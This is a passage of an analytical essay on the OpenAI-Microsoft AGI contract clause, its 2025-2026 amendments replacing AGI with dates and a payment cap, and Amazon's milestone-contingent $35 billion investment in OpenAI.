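OpenAI had another threat, unrelated to AGI. According to Edwards, its executives discussed asking regulators to examine the contract for breaches of antitrust law, which insiders called a "nuclear option". This also comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a complaint. The two companies were also arguing about Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was buying and whose technology it did not want Microsoft to have.

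Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI gained from the AGI clause, because the same negotiation covered so many other issues. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* lists several concessions Microsoft made in October 2025. Microsoft gave up any right to OpenAI's consumer hardware and allowed OpenAI to develop some products with other companies and release certain models for anyone to download. It may have agreed to these terms partly to weaken the AGI clause, or in return for its new stake and the $250 billion of cloud purchases.

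The size of Microsoft's stake does not show whether OpenAI won the negotiation. Before the deal, Microsoft was reportedly discussing 33 to 35 percent of the new corporation, and it received about 27 percent. Dilution may explain most of the difference, because Microsoft's earlier share of 32.5 percent did not count OpenAI's latest funding, and new shares reduce every existing holder's percentage.

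Microsoft also prepared for the possible loss of OpenAI's models. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, citing the *Times*, reports that by late 2024 both companies were trying to depend less on each other. Microsoft had hired Suleyman in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business, and his team began building models. But these offered limited protection while the contract capped the size of any model Microsoft could train. Microsoft could buy models from other companies, and Field reports that it began buying them from Anthropic in September 2025.

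Suppose the partner in the invented example has a substitute that would recover $10 billion of its $20 billion loss. Its expected loss from a declaration falls from $11.5 billion to $7.5 billion, and the concession that splits the difference falls from $8 billion to $6 billion. A substitute can therefore save a partner money even if nobody ever declares AGI.

Microsoft announced in November 2025, about three weeks after signing its new agreement with OpenAI, that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Given that timing, the stake is unlikely to have influenced the OpenAI talks much, although it may have helped Microsoft in 2026. The investment also had an ordinary commercial purpose, since Anthropic agreed in the same deal to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

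### Two assessments of the clause

Steven Levy, writing in Wired in 2025, saw merit in the clause because it protected OpenAI's mission and forced OpenAI and Microsoft to find a usable definition of AGI. Most AI companies can talk about AGI without defining it, but these two had to agree on wording, and they reportedly tightened it later with the profit test. The wording was still too vague to apply with confidence, however, and if Wired's source was right about the levels paper, the clause also discouraged OpenAI from publishing something more precise.

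The clause protected OpenAI's mission while it lasted, because Microsoft could not count on owning whatever OpenAI built next. But the public, for whose benefit OpenAI had reserved AGI, had no say in whether the clause stayed in force. OpenAI was willing to discuss giving it up as soon as it needed more capital than investors would provide with the clause in place.

Nadella expressed the opposite view in his "benchmark hacking" remark to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He argued, in a passage that Futurism quotes, that if AI was like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce growth on the same scale. He had an interest in saying so, because his company would have lost rights at AGI and his preferred benchmark, 10 percent growth, would probably come long after a system had met the contract's definition, if at all.

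The arithmetic still supports part of his complaint, because the contract rewards self-serving claims when a developer can profit from a declaration with a 20 percent chance of standing. Review by independent experts would remedy this. If they upheld a weak claim only 10 percent of the time, the established company's expected gain would fall to $2 billion, and it would lose money by declaring. Levy's defence of the clause is therefore much stronger for the version with an expert panel than for the one that left the decision to OpenAI's board.

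### Reading executives' statements about AGI

When a company has an AGI clause, its executives' opinions about AGI can affect its bargaining position. The table compares statements from 2025 and 2026 with the terms in force at the time.

| Date | Statement | Terms in force | Did it suit the speaker's company under the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | 2023 agreement | Yes |
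| February 2025 | Nadella: self-declared milestones are nonsense | 2023 agreement | Yes |
| August 2025 | Altman: AGI is not a very useful term | 2023 agreement, during talks to replace it | No |
| Late 2025 | Altman: AGI has already gone by | October 2025 agreement | Slightly |
| February 2026 | Altman: OpenAI has built AGI or nearly so; later, this was not literal | October 2025 agreement | The claim did, the retraction did not |
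| February 2026 | Nadella: AGI is not close | October 2025 agreement | Yes |
| September 2026 | Brockman: the AGI era has begun | No AGI clause | No effect |

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". This claim helped OpenAI against Microsoft, but it would also have appealed to investors and recruits. Field notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly predicted that what he calls "powerful AI" might arrive as early as 2026. Anthropic had no reported AGI clause, so Altman's optimism can be explained without a contract.

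That August, in a remark The Decoder quotes, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". This is harder to fit into the model, because a company hoping to frighten its partner with a declaration of AGI would not normally say that. Altman may have been preparing the public for a deal in which the clause mattered less, since the two companies signed their memorandum of understanding a month later. Or he may just have meant it, as by October he was also calling the term "hugely overloaded".

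After the October agreement, OpenAI had less to gain from casually claiming to have built AGI, because the panel had to approve a declaration before it ended the revenue share. But Altman's claims became bolder. In a podcast that Windows Central quotes, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, or as head of a major company or a very large laboratory, than any person, even one with AI's help.

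In February 2026, Forbes quoted Sam Altman as saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Satya Nadella responded in the Forbes article, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI", according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress*. Later that month, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", as Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports.

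Altman may have retracted the remark out of legal caution, in case Microsoft treated it as a declaration under the contract. He may also have been correcting an exaggeration. The retraction is more informative than the original claim because Altman gave up a position that favoured OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows why statements that favour the speaker deserve less weight. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is near, and an executive whose company benefits from that claim would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 70 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the executive say AGI is near should raise the reader's estimate only to 56 percent, while hearing the executive say it is distant should lower the estimate to 25 percent. Nadella's incentive is the reverse, so his doubts should change a reader's estimate only a little, and an admission from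 him that AGI had arrived should change it a lot.

By September 2026 the two companies had removed AGI from their contract, so neither had a contractual reason to claim that it was near or far off. According to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* by Hermes (2026), an automated blog, Altman called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" a few days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman claimed at the launch that OpenAI had reached AGI, then said "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term and that nothing stopped OpenAI from using it as one.

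Brockman's claim shows that OpenAI's leaders did not need an AGI clause to announce AGI, since they had other audiences, such as investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the launch came before a planned share listing, while cheap Chinese models were affecting what investors would pay for OpenAI and Anthropic. The clause may have restrained such claims while it existed. Altman took back his claim within days in February, when declaring AGI still had financial consequences, whereas Brockman, with the clause gone, could leave reporters to judge for themselves.

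Without a contract to satisfy, OpenAI also did not have to support the claim with evidence about paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials omitted GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks. OpenAI may have omitted it for an innocent reason, such as the test being too easy to separate the best models. But if Brockman had made the same claim a year earlier, while the 2023 agreement was still in force, Microsoft would have asked for that score first.

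## Replacing the AGI milestone with dates, caps and other events

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI terms in their contract with dates and a cap on payments. Two months earlier, OpenAI had signed a deal with Amazon in which $35 billion depended on either a public share offering or a milestone that Amazon has not disclosed. Together, the deals cover most of the options for a drafter who does not want to rely on AGI alone.

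### The amendment of 27 April 2026

According to an announcement that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both published, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though most will still come to Azure first.

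OpenAI's main gain from the amendment was the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Under the October 2025 terms, a finding of AGI would have given it much of that freedom. The amendment granted it immediately, without requiring OpenAI to prove anything about its models. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, thinks this freedom was the reason for the amendment. Amazon had a cloud event the next day, and Microsoft had been threatening to sue over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly approving what was happening anyway.

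In return, OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments. At a 20 percent share of revenue and third-quarter 2026 revenue levels, those payments come to about $8 billion a year. If the expert panel had verified AGI at the end of 2028, OpenAI would have saved the payments for 2029 and 2030, or $16 billion. If the probability of that was 25 percent, OpenAI gave up about $4 billion in expected savings.

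The companies have not disclosed the cap, but suppose it is $30 billion, counting only payments made after the amendment. Without a cap, OpenAI would pay about $37 billion by the end of 2030, so the cap would save it about $7 billion whether or not it built AGI. On these figures, OpenAI did well to accept a cap in place of the chance that reaching AGI would end its payments.

Microsoft lost at most four years and eight months of exclusivity. According to its October 2025 *Earnings Call Transcript*, its exclusive rights and the revenue share would both have ended after 2030 anyway. Siegler writes that OpenAI brought the end of its payments forward to 2030, but only the cap and the removal of the AGI milestone were new.

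Microsoft also profits when OpenAI sells through other clouds. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and according to the joint statement of February 2026, the revenue share covers those sales. If the revenue share still covers them, Microsoft receives $200 million of every $1 billion OpenAI earns through Amazon, until the payments reach the cap. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, expects the looser terms to ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking in customers.

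### How a cap can stand in for AGI

If OpenAI builds a system that makes it very rich, it will reach the cap and stop paying sooner, and nobody will have to decide what kind of system produced the money. If payments stayed at $8 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the hypothetical $30 billion cap in early 2030. If they grew by half each year, to $12 billion in the second year and $18 billion in the third, it would reach the cap around the end of 2028.

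A cap can also make disputes over what counts as revenue less bitter. If both companies expect OpenAI to reach the cap well before 2030, such a dispute affects only when Microsoft gets its money. But if they expect OpenAI to fall short, every disputed $1 billion of sales changes Microsoft's total by $200 million.

The "total cap" could cover everything OpenAI has paid since the partnership began or only what it pays after April 2026. The contract presumably specifies which, since the difference could be several billion dollars.

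### An ordinary ambiguity in place of an extraordinary one

The amendment also has at least one puzzling term. OpenAI must release its products on Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what a product needs. Siegler noticed the "and", which requires both conditions to hold. Foley paraphrases the phrase as "unable or unwilling", which requires only one.

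Suppose a new OpenAI product runs only on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft cannot support it now but says it wants to and will be ready in a year. If both conditions have to hold, OpenAI must wait for Microsoft. If either is enough, OpenAI can launch on Amazon's cloud immediately. The dispute could be expensive, but a judge could resolve it with ordinary evidence about chips and software, and changing one word in the contract would have prevented it.

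### AGI terms that might have survived

The announcement does not mention AGI, the expert panel or research IP. Foley takes the phrase about "technology progress" to mean that the AGI condition is gone. That reading is clearly right for the revenue share, the only term the phrase covers. AGI also no longer affects exclusivity, because no exclusivity remains.

It is less clear whether the companies deleted the AGI conditions on Microsoft's research rights and on the compute thresholds, replaced them with dates or left them alone. If they left the research condition alone, the panel would still be needed. The best evidence that neither condition survived is Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, though he was answering a reporter's question, not describing the contract clause by clause.

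Microsoft first disclosed how much it had earned from the partnership in its annual report for the year to June 2026. *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, an article on the Polish trade site CentrumXP, reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion. The $24.1 billion combines cloud services with the revenue share, so it does not show how much of the cap OpenAI has used.

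Investors should eventually learn more from OpenAI's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had submitted one confidentially. OpenAI then ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The new target is the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). US rules require a company to publish its statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and to file its most important contracts. But companies can black out parts of those contracts, as Amazon did with its OpenAI deal.

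### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It was to pay $15 billion on 31 March, subject to ordinary closing conditions. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, includes the letter that governs the other $35 billion. The letter sets out three ways that investment can go ahead.

| Route | Who starts it | How much Amazon buys | When |
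|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own choice | Amazon | Any part of the remaining shares | Six business days after its notice |
| "Mandatory Funding Event" | OpenAI, by reporting the event | All the remaining shares | Five business days after it receives OpenAI's notice |
| Public listing in the United States | OpenAI, by announcing its plan | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publishes its registration statement, whichever is later |

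Amazon blacked out the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, along with other details, saying the information was "not material". It also blacked out a "Specified Event" that can block a purchase for as long as the event lasts. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends.

The first route avoids a problem with the Microsoft clause. When only OpenAI could declare AGI, it could keep Microsoft under limits that Microsoft wanted to escape by not declaring it. If OpenAI never reported a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon could still buy the shares at the agreed price, so OpenAI would gain nothing by hiding the event. OpenAI also has to report the event within two business days.

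A false report would be a bigger problem. The letter as published names no panel or expert to check OpenAI's notice, so unless the blacked-out text includes a procedure, the dispute would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. Either company could ask the court to order the other to perform its obligations. The companies agreed that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that neither would have to post a bond, which removes two of the obstacles Microsoft would otherwise face in seeking an injunction. Damages cannot exceed the unpaid part of the commitment, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct.

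The expiry date is a weak point because a dispute about the trigger could outlast it. Suppose OpenAI had reported the event in mid-December 2028 and Amazon had honestly disagreed. Amazon's obligation to buy would have ended on 31 December, probably before any ruling. After that date the letter preserves liability only for a "willful and material breach", and an honest disagreement about a technical milestone might not qualify. A drafter can avoid this by pausing the time left before expiry while a dispute about the trigger is pending.

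### Whether the secret milestone was AGI

Two days before the deal, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI's executives. Reuters relayed the report in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Sharma) but could not immediately verify it.

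Later reports are consistent with this one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes the alternative to a listing as a "technological milestone". Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the AGI condition and quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which refers only to "specified milestones". The plural suggests that the Mandatory Funding Event may have had several parts, and AGI could have been one of them or an alternative to the others.

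On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This rules out a clause like Microsoft's, under which a partner loses rights when AGI is reached. It is compatible with The Information's report, because a deal that requires an investor to pay when AGI is reached does not stop at that point. GeekWire read the remark more broadly, as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

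An AGI milestone is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the press, and Amazon's filings do not name the event. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had reversed the term's usual effect. Microsoft's clause made investors wary because they could lose their rights if OpenAI succeeded, whereas Amazon would have promised more money in that event and received OpenAI shares.

### What released the money

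Amazon paid in full within five months. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed in a 31 July filing that it had invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. PYMNTS, citing The Information, adds that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon gave no reason for paying.

Under the letter, a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within days. Amazon's first payment of $13.7 billion covered only about 39 percent of them, so it was probably voluntary unless a legal restriction prevented a full purchase. The second payment completed the commitment, so it could have been voluntary or mandatory. A listing is an unlikely cause, because that trigger required OpenAI to publish a registration statement, and the one it had submitted in June was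 confidential.

Amazon had good commercial reasons to buy without any milestone. Its price was fixed by a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and by December OpenAI was seeking new money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had also promised to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and needed cash to do so. But Amazon could have kept its right to the same price until 2028 while waiting to see how OpenAI did, so its decision to pay early is still somewhat surprising.

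The payment is weak evidence that OpenAI had reached any milestone and even weaker evidence that it had reached AGI. GPT-6 Astra's launch and Brockman's AGI claim cannot have prompted the payment, because they came more than a month later. If other rights depend on whether a milestone has occurred, the contract should require the paying party to state which route it is using.

### Four kinds of trigger

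The table compares the options for parties that share OpenAI's 2019 goal of keeping AGI out of ordinary commercial control.

| Trigger | Certainty | Ease of manipulation | Cost of a dispute | Fit with the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date, such as the end of 2032 | Complete | Very hard, since both sides must agree to move it | Very low | Poor, because the date is the same whatever OpenAI builds |
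| A money cap, as on the revenue share | The amount is certain but not when OpenAI will reach it | Moderate, since a company can delay sales or move them to an affiliate | Fairly low, because accountants can settle most questions | Good for limiting payments, useless for limiting access |
| A corporate event, such as a US listing | Easy to recognise, but it may never happen | The company chooses the timing, though at great expense and in public | Low | Poor, because a listing has little to do with what AI can do |
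| A technical milestone, such as AGI | Low | High for whoever declares it or chooses the tests | High, and possibly years in court | Best, if the decision-maker gets it right |

A listing is a sensible trigger for an investor's money because the investor will soon be able to sell its shares, but it still needs careful wording. Amazon's obligation covers a listing that OpenAI completes "directly or indirectly", which should include a merger with a listed company. The listing must be in the United States, so one solely in London would not have counted.

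Much of the trouble with the old Microsoft clause came from making all its consequences depend on one event. The amendment uses a date for access to models, and a date and a cap for payments. A contract can use a different trigger for each consequence, and a technical milestone is worth its drawbacks only where no other trigger would work. Payment terms rarely need such a milestone, but terms on control over a dangerous system might.

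Drafters can also combine triggers so that less depends on the vaguest one. Suppose that in 2027 Amazon had not yet invested its $35 billion and the companies disagreed about whether the secret milestone had been met. If there was an 80 percent chance that OpenAI would list its shares before the commitment expired, Amazon would probably have to invest anyway. The disagreement would matter only in the other 20 percent of cases, so it would concern an expected $7 billion of investment. Amazon would have even less at stake than that, because it would get shares in return. The Microsoft clause had no second trigger of this kind for a declaration that OpenAI wanted and Microsoft opposed, although the end dates limited what the two companies could fight over.

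### What the fixed dates gave up

A fixed date does not change if AGI arrives early. If OpenAI starts selling a system in 2028 that does most paid work better than people, Microsoft can use it until the end of 2032, and OpenAI can also license it to Amazon and Google. The 2019 terms would have left that system with OpenAI, under a nonprofit whose purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone.

The date can also come too early. If OpenAI's models are still far from AGI in January 2033, Microsoft will lose its licence to new models even though the original reason for ending the licence will not have arisen.

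A defender of the April amendment can correctly reply that OpenAI gave up most of the protection in October, when it agreed to let Microsoft have post-AGI models in exchange for Microsoft's consent to OpenAI's restructuring. After that, exclusivity affected only which companies could sell the technology, not whether any company could. Ending exclusivity may even have served the OpenAI Charter's promise not to "unduly concentrate power", since a single large company no longer has sole rights to sell the models.

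The argument that the clause might never have been enforceable is weaker. Some Microsoft executives reportedly doubted that it was, but no court ruled on it, and Delaware judges have enforced vague technical milestones in drug contracts. A judge would more likely have applied the definition of AGI than refused to, though the result would have been unpredictable.

OpenAI's safety committee and directors can still hold back a dangerous system without calling it AGI, but they have to choose to do so. The carve-out would have taken effect under the contract once the board declared AGI, even if managers were eager to sell.

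The licence could instead depend on release. Microsoft would receive any model that OpenAI offered to paying customers, but none that it withheld from everyone. The October 2025 terms came close to this by treating models for internal use as research IP. Both sides can observe whether a model is on sale, and OpenAI could not use the rule to shut out Microsoft without giving up its own sales. The contract would have to define release carefully, or OpenAI could keep a model "internal" while selling the work it does. The rule also would not stop a company from keeping a powerful system to itself and misusing it.
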